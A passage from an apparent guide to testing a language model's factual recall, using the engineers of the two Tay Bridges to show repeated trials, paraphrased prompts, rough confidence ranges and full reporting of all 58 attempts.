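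| Neutral context | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Request for more | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The tester then checks Barlow's name in a reference book on engineering history. Another chatbot would be a poor substitute because it probably learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistake. The check could also show that the tester's own answer was incomplete. Barlow's son Crawford also worked on the bridge, so a reply that names both men is right.

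With neutral context, the model named Barlow eight times out of ten. If the context had only narrowed the choice to three engineers and the model had picked one at random each time, the chance of it naming him that often would be about 0.3%. But the model might still name Barlow whenever a prompt mentions the Tay. To check, the tester asks about the first bridge ten times with the same context, and all ten replies name Bouch. The model has very probably stored the right answer and can tell the two bridges apart.

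Averaged across the original question and its paraphrases, the model answered correctly in 11 of 30 attempts, or 37%. Results varied widely between paraphrases. The model answered "Who engineered the replacement for the bridge that fell in 1879?" correctly all four times, and got another wording wrong all four times. With so few attempts, each of these figures is rough. Two right answers out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56%.

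The last step is to report all 58 attempts, including the ten about the first bridge, along with the exact prompts. A reader who saw only the first reply would conclude that the model had never heard of Barlow, while one who saw only the eight successes with context would expect the model to name him nearly every time. The second reader might then trust the answer "Thomas Bouch" after asking the question in their own words.
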